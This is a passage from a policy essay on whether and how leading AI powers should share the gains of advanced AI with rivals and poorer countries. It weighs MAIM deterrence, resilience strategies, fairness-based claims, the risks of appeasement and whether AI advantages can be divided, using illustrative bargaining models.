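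Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. If states can't see each other's progress and fear a sudden breakthrough, they may attack too early, whatever their official doctrine. An agreed ladder of responses and better inspections would at least make their behaviour easier to predict. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less convincing on Mazarr's worry about misunderstanding, because a government that has announced it will sabotage certain projects has to decide, on poor evidence, whether a given project is one of them.

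Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat may give a state no reason to stop, because giving up its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose finishing the programme is worth 100 to the state, and sabotage would prevent this nine times in ten. If stopping leaves the state with nothing, carrying on is still worth 10 on average, minus the cost of the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, since the state has to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. That might slow the state down, but it would still get nothing for stopping. Promising it a share of the gains worth 20 if it held back would make stopping the better choice.

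The dispute over thresholds is harder to settle. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. David Abecassis argues that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. No rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke that response.

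But people would know at once if the grid went down, whereas a recursion may look much like ordinary AI research, with AI taking over from the last human researchers one task at a time. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this problem with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and never does anything that seems worth a fight. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could get past a Chinese threat in the same way, by adding computing power and enlarging its training runs a little at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose responding early with small acts of sabotage, to warn a state that it is going too far.

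MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international ban on frontier AI development, which member states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Both depend on spotting a dangerous project in time and being able to stop it. A treaty would have the advantage of defining violations in advance, so a state that complied would know it had done enough.

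Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the chance of each. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen. The figures are rough, but they suggest that nobody should rely on sabotage alone. A believable offer to share would most directly lower the first probability.

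### Stability without threats of sabotage

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, rests instead on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, the United States and China have less to fear from each other's programmes than from a long series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

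Mazarr recommends that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States use its new capabilities with visible restraint so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the work would go into resilience to attacks and accidents, including hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI facilities, protecting power and water systems, and training people to cope when services fail. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough on their own.

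Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should be able to survive the arrival of AGI no matter who gets there first. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to keep as many options as possible open to decision-makers, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

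Neither strategy requires the United States to give a rival part of its gains. Yet resilience affects incentives much as a guaranteed share does. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to cut corners or strike first. It also does not have to trust the winner. But American resilience would not calm China, and might alarm it if American leaders seemed to be preparing to race without fear of being stopped. China could build its own defences, or the United States could offer it something.

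### Why a threat needs a promise

Schelling's account of threats explains why that offer might matter. A threat is supposed to give the other side a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes they won't be shot if they stop. If an enemy thinks an attack is coming whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply and may lead it to attack sooner. Schelling found the same need for assurances in everyday life. A library that wants its overdue books back may have to promise to forgive the people who return them.

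He also distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop someone from starting something, from "compellence", which tries to make them do something. A state that deters can draw a line and wait, but one that compels has to set a deadline, say how much it wants and convince the other side that it will not come back for more. Trying to stop something already under way raises some of the same problems. A threat against future recursions would be closer to deterrence, at least until someone began one. But both countries are already building advanced AI, so a demand to slow down or open a data centre to inspectors would be compellence, and a government that agreed would want to know what its rival might demand next.

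Assurances are often harder to supply than threats. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly finds that strong states succeed in only about a third of their attempts to coerce others. He argues that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it gives in, and illustrates this with efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme, but the United States took part in a military intervention against his government in 2011. A government considering whether to give up a frontier AI programme could reasonably fear the same outcome.

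Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power makes a state's promises of restraint harder to believe. A stronger state can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily return with new demands. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. They varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

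Survey respondents found China's threats more credible and its promises less credible when China was stronger. A record of restraint made its promises more credible, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise. They were ordinary citizens with far less at stake than a government in a real crisis, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. If the direction is right, a country pulling ahead in AI will find it harder to reassure others just as its threats become more frightening. It would do better to build a record of restraint early, for example by sharing some of the gains before anyone has won.

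The game from Abraham and colleagues shows how threats, assurances and shares can work together. With a transfer of 20, a country would hold back only if it was at least 80 percent sure of its rival's restraint. If speeding up also brought an expected loss of 3 from sabotage, 50 percent would be enough. But if the country expected the same loss even when it held back, the threat would have no effect and the figure would return to 80 percent. A larger share would still help, provided the country expected to survive to collect it.

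### Where threats and promises conflict

It is difficult to prepare for sabotage and build trust at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to stockpile ways of attacking one another's AI projects, but anyone who discovered a foreign hacker's hidden access to a data centre would not know whether it was meant for emergencies or for imminent use. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, calls this an "assurance dilemma", because what coercers do to strengthen a threat undermines the promise that goes with it. Mazarr would have both governments give up the threat. They could instead keep it only for an intelligence recursion and promise to leave other AI work alone, but that would require them to be able to tell a recursion from other work.

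Sharing can also weaken the threat of sabotage. If China were sure of a good share, it would be less willing to risk war to stop an American project, and American leaders might then feel safer about racing. The effect depends on what worries China most. A share would reduce its fear of defeat, but not its fear that the United States would lose control of a superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect even American allies to feel. China might therefore accept its share and still threaten any project it considered reckless.

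Advice about data centres conflicts more directly. Delaney makes opposite recommendations to people who favour MAIM and people who would rather the United States race. MAIM's supporters should leave data centres open to sabotage and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't need missiles. Those who want to race should fortify data centres and spread training across many sites. Mazarr also wants fortified and scattered facilities, but his aim is to make a first strike pointless. He compares them to the submarines and missile silos of the Cold War, which kept the peace because neither side could destroy them all.

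Both arrangements might be stable, but moving from one to the other could be dangerous. Fortifying data centres takes years, and a rival that relied on sabotage would see that it was losing the ability to attack. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, except that the shift in power comes from protecting data centres rather than building up armies. The two countries could reduce the danger by fortifying at the same pace, or by agreeing how to divide the gains before either started.

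Vulnerable data centres also make a leader's promise to share its gains somewhat more credible, because it could expect rivals to retaliate against its AI systems if it stopped sharing. A leader with invulnerable data centres would have less reason to keep its word. But leaving data centres exposed to foreign governments may also expose them to other attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists but not the most capable states, and that level will be difficult to maintain if AI gives weaker attackers the skills of stronger ones.

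Under MAIM, a project is safe only if no capable rival finds it intolerable, so a settlement between the United States and China might not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Russia would therefore need an offer too under the argument from incentives, though its claim to one would rest mainly on the damage it could do.

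## Sharing because it is fair, and whom each rationale would pay

Many people would find it unjust to pay Russia because of the damage it could do, especially if countries that threatened nobody received nothing. On the fairness view, people have a claim to part of AI's gains whether or not they could disrupt anything.

### Compensation for bearing a risk

One argument from fairness rests on the risk that AI imposes on everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. A superintelligence that went wrong could kill her along with everyone else, and nobody has asked whether she accepts that risk. If things go well, they argue, fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits that matches her share of the risk.

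They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others expose to danger, without waiting to see whether any harm follows. Paying after the harm doesn't work if the victims are dead or the culprit has no money. Both could be true after an AI catastrophe, so the compensation has to come from the gains if the technology succeeds.

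The amounts could be large. Suppose every doubling of the girl's income is worth the same to her, and dying would be 20 times as bad as one doubling is good. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, success has to slightly more than double her income to make the gamble worthwhile for her. At 10 percent, it has to raise her income almost fivefold, and at 20 percent, 32-fold.

If payments rose with the danger, developers would have a reason to be careful, because they would owe less for a safer system. But someone would have to estimate the danger, and a developer who thought it negligible would dispute the bill. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both.

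Compensating the girl is also not the same as getting her consent, since she might refuse the gamble at any price. Bostrom and colleagues add that consent could become unreliable if AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal. They suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. The same problem could affect a sharing treaty between a leading AI power and a country with much weaker systems.

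### Claims from need, birth and contribution

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, mention imposed risk only briefly and defend sharing on other grounds. They begin by contrasting two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that the forceps might have made safer. Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies such as advanced AI.

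The argument from human rights supports sharing with people in need. If people lack food, health care or education, those who control a technology that could help provide these may have a duty to do so, particularly when governments fail to. Widespread extreme poverty makes this duty urgent, but it ends once people's basic needs are met. The argument from beneficence has no such limit, because it applies whenever developers could do a great deal of good with little sacrifice.

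Other arguments would extend the claim to people who are not poor. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that people born in luckier places should help to reduce such gaps. Developers also rely on centuries of shared knowledge and on people all over the world who mine minerals, teach and pay taxes. The rules of the world economy affect everyone, whether or not they accept them, and often favour rich countries. AI companies benefit from those rules and so share responsibility for making the results fairer.

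Critics can dispute any of these arguments. A libertarian might accept that being born poor is bad luck but deny that this creates a duty for anyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the arguments rest on different premises, so the conclusion does not depend on any single one. They allow that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only the idea that inventors have an exclusive right to the benefits. They do not settle how much everyone else should get.

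Self-determination gives countries a claim to something other than money. Dennis and colleagues warn that gifts can deepen a poorer country's dependence on foreign AI if the terms ban it from developing competing models or require it to use the giver's cloud services. Under a Kyoto Protocol climate programme, restrictive patent clauses made it harder for recipient countries to adapt green technologies to local needs. A country that wants independence would therefore ask for computing power, training and the right to build its own systems. A leader in AI that is worried about security would be least willing to give these.

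### Justice as a bargain

When payments depend on incentives, a country's ability to do damage matters more than any of this. Suppose a leading AI power expects to gain 1,000, and sabotage by a rival would reduce that gain by 300 in expectation and be worth 150 to the rival. Both would prefer a payment between 150 and 300 to the sabotage. A poor country that cannot disrupt the programme can't extract any payment, even though a catastrophe would kill its people too.

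Rawls objected to treating the outcome of such a bargain as just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that an agreement with no limits on the parties' starting positions may distribute "to each according to his threat advantage". The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave an example in a lecture published in 1955. Two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, are free to play only during the same hour each evening. The trumpeter minds less than the pianist if both play at once, which gives him the stronger threat. Braithwaite calculated that the trumpeter should play on 27 evenings for every 16 the pianist gets.

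The political philosopher Brian Barry began *Theories of Justice* with this case of "noxious neighbours". Il Sole 24 Ore applies it to delivery riders who accept badly paid work because they would otherwise earn nothing. Both sides gain, but the terms may reflect little more than their unequal bargaining power.

Even a theory of justice based on self-interest need not reward threats. David Gauthier, a leading defender of justice as mutual advantage, argued that moral rules are the ones rational people would accept because each gains from cooperating. He also held that nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage they got by making others worse off. On this view, the rival deserves nothing just for refraining from sabotage. If it contributed safety research that raised the total gains by 200, it would receive 100, because Gauthier's rule requires each side to give up the same proportion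 of the most it could hope for. The poor country would still receive nothing if it had nothing to contribute.

Gauthier's restriction could also count against the leader, because it would be getting rich partly by exposing everyone else to danger. If that danger makes others worse off, the leader might have to compensate them before any bargaining began. The girl in Azerbaijan could then have a claim even under a theory that would otherwise entitle her to little.

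Barry contrasted mutual advantage with justice as impartiality, which he preferred. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) explains that Barry wanted rules that nobody seeking terms everyone could accept could reasonably reject. The parties know their own circumstances, but they have to treat one another as equals and cannot justify a rule to those who do badly by pointing to how well others do. A poor country could reasonably reject an agreement that paid only its better-armed neighbours. But critics such as Richard Arneson complain that the word "reasonably" leaves too much open. The test seems to rule out giving the poor country nothing, but it doesn't settle how much the country should get.

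Barry also thought that mutual advantage was unstable, because people who joined an agreement out of self-interest would cheat whenever they could get away with it. Gauthier replied that people do better in the long run if others trust them, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff added that some cheating is harmless as long as it does not spread. These replies are fair for a society of many people who need one another, but weaker for an AI race, where a single winner that no longer needed partners could end the arrangement.

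Another philosopher, Peter Vanderschraaf, has tried to show that self-interested people would share even with the powerless. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes his model, in which chance decides who produces a good in each round and who receives it. Some recipients can destroy the good if they dislike the producer's offer, and others can do nothing. Because everyone is sometimes helpless, everyone does better if producers always hand over half. Players enforce this rule by refusing to share with anyone who has broken it.

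Eriksson objects that producers lose their reason to share with anyone they know will always be helpless. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* also discusses the objection that such theories cannot guarantee protection for vulnerable people. The insurance argument for sharing AI's gains has the weakness Eriksson describes, because a country with a permanent lead would know that it would never be in need.

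### How the recipients differ

Suppose the leader sets aside 300 for the rival and the poor country. The rival has 200 million people, 20 million of them poor. The poor country has 100 million people, 80 million of them poor. The table compares payments based on the power to do damage with equal payments to everyone at risk and equal payments to every poor person.

| Basis for sharing | Rival receives | Poor country receives |
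|---|---|---|
| Power to sabotage | 300 | 0 |
| Exposure to the risk | 200 | 100 |
| Poverty | 60 | 240 |

If the leader then made its data centres immune to sabotage, the payments in the first row would both fall to zero. Payments based on exposure to the risk would still be due after the danger had passed, because people had already borne that risk. Payments based on poverty would continue until nobody was poor. After that, people would need a different argument for a share, such as their contribution to the knowledge behind AI.

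This gives a rival a reason to care about fairness too. If it expects to lose its means of sabotage, it is better off with a claim based on its population than with a larger one based on threats, because the population claim would remain valid. However, others might still not honour it.

The recipients also differ. A threat gives bargaining power to the government or faction that could carry it out, whereas fairness gives the girl in Azerbaijan a claim of her own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that international rules let national elites profit from natural resources that arguably belong to their people. Elites could capture payments to governments in the same way. A scheme based on fairness would therefore need a way to reach individuals, but a government might demand control of the money in exchange for giving up sabotage.

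### Whether paying off threats invites more

Paying a rival not to attack is a form of appeasement, and the usual objection is that it encourages others to make threats. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, traces this argument to ancient Athens and sets out its modern version. Economists first developed that version to explain why a chain store might fight a costly price war in one town to keep competitors out of others. If the store gives way once, other competitors learn that it is weak.

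Treisman accepts that this can happen but shows that it depends on how much each side loses by fighting. Suppose a powerful state demands 15 from each of two challengers in turn, and each side loses 10 in any fight. A strong state would win the 15 by fighting and a weak one would win nothing. The challengers think there is a 70 percent chance that the state is strong. If even a weak state would fight the first challenger to protect its reputation, the second learns nothing from that fight. If the state is strong, it will fight again and the second challenger will lose 25, the 15 demanded plus 10 from fighting. A weak state would give way because it has no later challenger to impress. The second challenger therefore expects to lose 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 by resisting, which is more than 15, so it gives in.

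Now suppose the first fight drains the state so much that even a strong one could win only 7.5 in the second. Fighting again would not be worth the cost of 10, so the second challenger can safely refuse to pay. The state would do better to give way to the first challenger and keep its strength. The second challenger would not take this as a sign of weakness, because a strong state would have done the same.

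Treisman finds the same pattern in history. Britain gave way to the United States in a dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96, but two years later it made France back down in a confrontation at Fashoda, in Sudan. Spain under Philip IV fought to protect its reputation and ran short of money. While it was fighting in Italy, funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. These cases show that concessions do not always invite more challenges, though they do not establish how often this happens. Treisman says that either conceding or fighting can often be rational under the same conditions.

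Treisman also agrees that a state should never concede to a challenger that could use the concession to destroy it immediately. This is a reason for an AI leader to share benefits rather than power.

Payments also give other countries a reason to acquire the means to make threats. In Treisman's model, a state demands less from challengers that would lose little by fighting, and the challengers cannot change how much they would lose. Real governments, however, can build up their hacking forces. If a third country could spend 50 to gain the same bargaining power as the rival, it could then collect at least 150 for not using that power. Bostrom and colleagues set aside any policy that would be bad for everyone if all adopted it, such as one that gives each side more reason to attack the other. Paying countries according to the harm they could do seems open to the same objection.

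A share that follows a fixed rule avoids this, because a country receives the same amount whether or not it can attack. The 50 spent on hacking would be wasted if the leader refused to pay extra to those who threatened it. Refusing would be hard while an attack could still cost the leader 300, but easier if a country lost its share by attacking. In the example, the rival would not give up a share of 200 for sabotage worth 150 to it, but would give up a share of 60.

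The rule therefore has to give enough to the countries that could do the most harm. The leader would have to spend about 225 to give the rival just over 150 if it paid everyone at risk equally, and about 750 if it paid only the poor. Sabotage would cost the leader 300, so it would spend 225 out of self-interest but would need another reason to spend 750.

The real proportions are less favourable. China has less than a fifth of the people outside the United States, so an equal payment that gave China 150 would cost more than 800. Russia has only about 2 percent, so an equal payment could not give it 150 out of a total of 1,000. Unless AI makes the total enormous, a universal share would probably have to be combined with separate agreements with the most dangerous rivals. Those agreements could pay for something useful, such as accepting inspections, but countries might still start AI programmes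 to be paid for restraining them. Excluding programmes started after a cut-off date would reduce that temptation.

### Where fairness and self-interest agree

The two rationales are most alike when the leader depends on many countries. People far from the leading laboratories mine the minerals and help maintain the knowledge that AI depends on, so even a theory of mutual advantage gives them some claim to a share of the gains. Eriksson cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's point that some people outside a country contribute to its wealth and some people inside it don't. But this argument covers only people whose contributions still matter, and AI could make much of their work unnecessary.

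A leader can also have a selfish reason to share even if nobody threatens it, because sharing can make it safer. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision between satellites would harm everyone. A leader could have the same reason to share AI that detects new diseases or defends computer networks. Such help would go to any country where an outbreak or attack might start, including poor countries that cannot make threats.

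Some people also hold that an arrangement will last only if people think it is fair, because nobody will defend one they resent. Barry's theory relies on the related idea that most people want to live under rules that everyone freely accepts. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports a more practical version, in which wider trust makes agreements cheaper to enforce. If officers or voters thought an AI settlement was fair, they might resist a leader who tried to cancel it, even if doing so left them somewhat worse off.

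Fairness may make a settlement more stable, but the claim that people defend only what they think is fair is too strong. The ultimatum games described earlier give it limited support, because people rejected small shares less often when the sums were large. Fear and habit can also keep unfair arrangements going for a long time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the present world economy unjust, yet it has survived for decades.

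### Who has received access so far

Market access has not closely matched either rationale. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was available in parts of Ukraine and in every other member state of the United Nations except Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Anthropic's Claude was unavailable in the same seven countries and in Libya and Myanmar. So most poor countries could use the leading American chatbots, but China and Russia, the two rivals most important to reassure under the argument about incentives, could not. This did China little harm, since it had capable models of its own.

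The official reasons for sharing also vary. China lists "shared benefits" as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and OpenAI's charter begins with a commitment to distribute benefits broadly. Trump administration officials, by contrast, have promoted American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. By that reasoning, help should go first to countries that might otherwise turn to China. American policymakers have pursued partnerships with Gulf states, which fit this reasoning better than they fit a rule based on need.

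Payments to everyone have so far only been proposed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a proposed "Windfall Trust" that would hold part of AI's returns for all living people, and a call by UN Secretary-General António Guterres for a global AI fund. They also point out that two billion people have no internet access and so cannot use even a free chatbot.

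## Whether the advantages of advanced AI can be divided

A global fund could split money among eight billion people, but much of what governments want from AI is not money. In the earlier windfall example, money made up two-fifths of the prize and control made up the rest, so a pledge of half the money shared only a fifth of the prize. A promise to share can reassure a rival only if the winner can hand over the part the rival cares about.

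### What there is to divide

| Advantage | Does it split? | Can the giver take it back? | Does one side's use threaten the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | In any proportion | Only future payments | Only if it buys weapons or chips |
| Access to models | By user, quota or subject | Yes, at once | Depends on the capabilities offered |
| Computing power | By chip or by hour | Yes in the giver's data centres, no once shipped | Often, since it can train or run military systems |
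| Model weights | No | No | Yes, if the model has dangerous capabilities |
| Military capability | Forces do, superiority does not | Rarely | Yes |
| Decisions over deployment | By subject, by turns or through vetoes | Only while the giver controls the machines | Yes, if the system affects both |

The advantages that are easiest to divide are mostly also the easiest for the giver to withdraw, so offers to share them reassure recipients the least.

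A leading country can share part of its advantage by choosing which models to hand over, although each model's weights only work as a complete set. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index since September 2024. At that rate, a country that released each model's weights a year late would keep a lead of about 14 points and share all its earlier gains. Countries could negotiate the length of the delay as they would a percentage.

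Computing power can be divided as neatly as money, but two countries cannot use the same chip at the same time. Sharing access to AI has this problem only to the extent that answering more requests takes more chips. Military superiority is the hardest to share, because two countries cannot each be able to defeat the other, even if both have more drones. The purely defensive systems that Drexler envisions would be an exception.

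### Why few prizes are truly indivisible

Fearon and Powell wrote about territory and thrones, so applying their work to AI requires inference. Fearon's example of two princes and one throne comes from Spain, where a dispute over the succession led to the Franco-Prussian War. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Fearon thinks that when issues look indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics. For instance, nationalism made it harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade territory than it had been for rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth.

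The same could happen with AI. Chips are easy to count and ship, but an American president might be unable to send them to China even in exchange for something that made the United States safer.

Fearon also mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. New contracts keep coming up, so a family that loses one draw may win the next. Many decisions about AI also recur, such as whose medical AI two countries should approve first. A system that gave its owner lasting superiority would be more like the throne, since whoever had the first turn could refuse to give it up.

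Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a lottery to show that a peaceful deal does not require a divisible prize. Suppose only one of two countries can control a superintelligence worth 100. If they fought over it, A would win 60 percent of the time and the war would destroy a fifth of the value, so A could expect 48 and B 32. If they drew lots with the same odds, A could expect 60 and B 40. Both would prefer the lottery to war, but if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 32 from starting a war.

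Powell compares such a draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. With superintelligence, the loser of the draw would be tempted to break the agreement until the winner's system worked. After that, the loser would have to trust the winner to make any consolation payment it had promised.

Some concessions also change the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia at Munich and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such a place strengthens its opponent, which can then demand more. By analogy, chips and weights are riskier to concede than money. In the first bargaining example, B had a 40 percent chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so it would accept any share above 30. If A gave B chips that raised B's chance of winning to 55 percent, B would want at least 45. A would have to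 count the extra 15 as part of what it gives up by handing over the chips.

### How claims come to seem indivisible

Some things that are easy to divide physically are almost impossible to divide politically. The political scientist Ron Hassner calls holy places "non-fungible", and Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, contrasts them with mineral deposits and farmland, which rivals can exchange, divide or pay compensation for. According to Powell, Hassner also argues that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible.

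Another political scientist, Stacie Goddard, blames the arguments that leaders use to justify their claims. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), which discusses Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir, she argues that leaders choose whatever justifications help them at the bargaining table. Some justifications let each side see the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock both sides into positions they can't leave. *Territoriality and Beyond* (Carpenter 2009) quotes Goddard's point that most of these politicians want support at home and create the deadlock unintentionally.

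Revenue and computing power are more like mineral deposits than holy places, but if Goddard is right, the way leaders talk about AI could make even these hard to share. A president who told voters that the race was between freedom and tyranny would struggle to explain why the loser should get 30 percent of the gains. One who talked about curing diseases would have more room to compromise. If Hassner is right about long disputes, it would also be better to negotiate before years of such talk have shaped public opinion.

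Political scientists disagree about how easily such positions can change. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, quotes Monica Toft's objection that a belief people have constructed may be as hard to change as a physical fact. Sosis is more hopeful about land than about temples or holy objects. A temple has clear boundaries, but people's idea of a sacred land is abstract and may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute, so they can keep the idea while giving up some of the ground. Israeli governments had declared since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over its governance in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. This suggests that leaders can divide something they have called indivisible, although giving up Gaza did not bring peace.

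"Leadership in AI" is abstract enough that the United States and China could each claim it while dividing chips, markets and revenue between them. Business Today (2026) reports that the United States leads in top models and high-impact patents and that China is ahead in other areas, so each government can already claim to lead in some respects. Sharing the claim to leadership would not help if one side had a system that could defeat the other, because the danger would remain however people described it.

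### A sudden advantage or a gradual one

Researchers disagree about whether such a system is likely to appear all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country with the only superintelligence could be as overwhelming to other countries as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. If so, that country could in principle still share revenue and access, but it could also take back whatever it gave.

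Mazarr forecasts slow, uneven progress, partly because he thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps a lot, he argues, people will need years to test discoveries and manufacture products. He also expects superintelligence to require several new approaches to training, which would make progress even more uneven. If progress is uneven, a country ahead in one field would probably be behind a rival in another, so both countries would have something to trade at every stage.

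Powell's theory helps to explain why the speed matters. Suppose A and B share a stream of yearly income with a total value today of 100, where each year's income counts for 10 percent less than the last. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 40 to 90 percent, and a war would destroy a fifth of the income. If B attacks now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 80, so it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48.

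If A's chance of winning rises within a single year, A can offer B all of the first year's income, which is worth 10. After that, A could get 72 out of every 100 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise B more than the other 28, which are worth about 25 today. B can therefore expect at most about 35 from peace, so it attacks. If A's chance rises by five points a year for ten years, A can give B most of the income in the early years and less later, and neither side ever does better by fighting.

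This depends on how much B cares about the distant future. If B valued each year's income only 1 percent less than the previous year's, it could expect at most 35 from peace even if the change took ten years, so it would still attack. Rapid growth would have a similar effect, because anything A could offer in the early years would be small compared with what came later. A gradual transition makes a bargain easier to reach, but a patient government that foresaw the shift might still prefer to fight early.

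Mazarr acknowledges that governments' beliefs also matter. He says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. But he accepts that this could change if either side saw itself approaching a single threshold that might mean strategic defeat.

### How large the leads have been

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits the gradual view. Business Today reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the gap fell from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the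 previous year to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June.

These sources disagree partly because they measure different things. According to the Stanford report, China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. Epoch AI's index put R1 about three points behind OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month before R1. At the recent rate of progress, three points is less than three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models appear only every few weeks or months and seldom have identical scores, so comparing a Chinese model with the American one scoring just above or below it will overstate or understate the lag. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results.

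The leading companies have been even closer to one another. Among models released between February and April 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152. The uncertainty ranges of all five scores overlap, and the difference between the highest and lowest is less than seven months of progress.

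A company that could be overtaken within months has good reason to want a share of its rivals' gains. However, public tests don't cover the stronger models that companies keep in-house, so the true gaps could be wider. A country's score is also a poor guide to how well its armed forces could use the technology.

A short lead could also become more valuable if progress sped up. Progress has already sped up somewhat, with the index rising by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. No developer moved out of its rivals' reach as a result. But if AI began to do research ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. The leading country might then gain a decisive advantage before its rival could respond. Recent leads are therefore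 good evidence that there is something to trade now, but weaker evidence that there will be later.

### Sharing control of what cannot be split

If the parties can't divide a system, they might control it together. Slantchev's *The Causes of War* (2005) lists shared control and side payments in its outline of the problem of indivisible stakes. For AI, shared control could mean a joint programme, a veto over deployment for each side, or a developer that belongs to no single country.

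*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a modest joint programme, an "AI Safety Project" modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. Companies would have to open their models to outsiders and give up some of their best safety researchers, which Ho and colleagues think may not be worthwhile. Members would keep their own AI programmes, so the project would leave the race largely unchanged.

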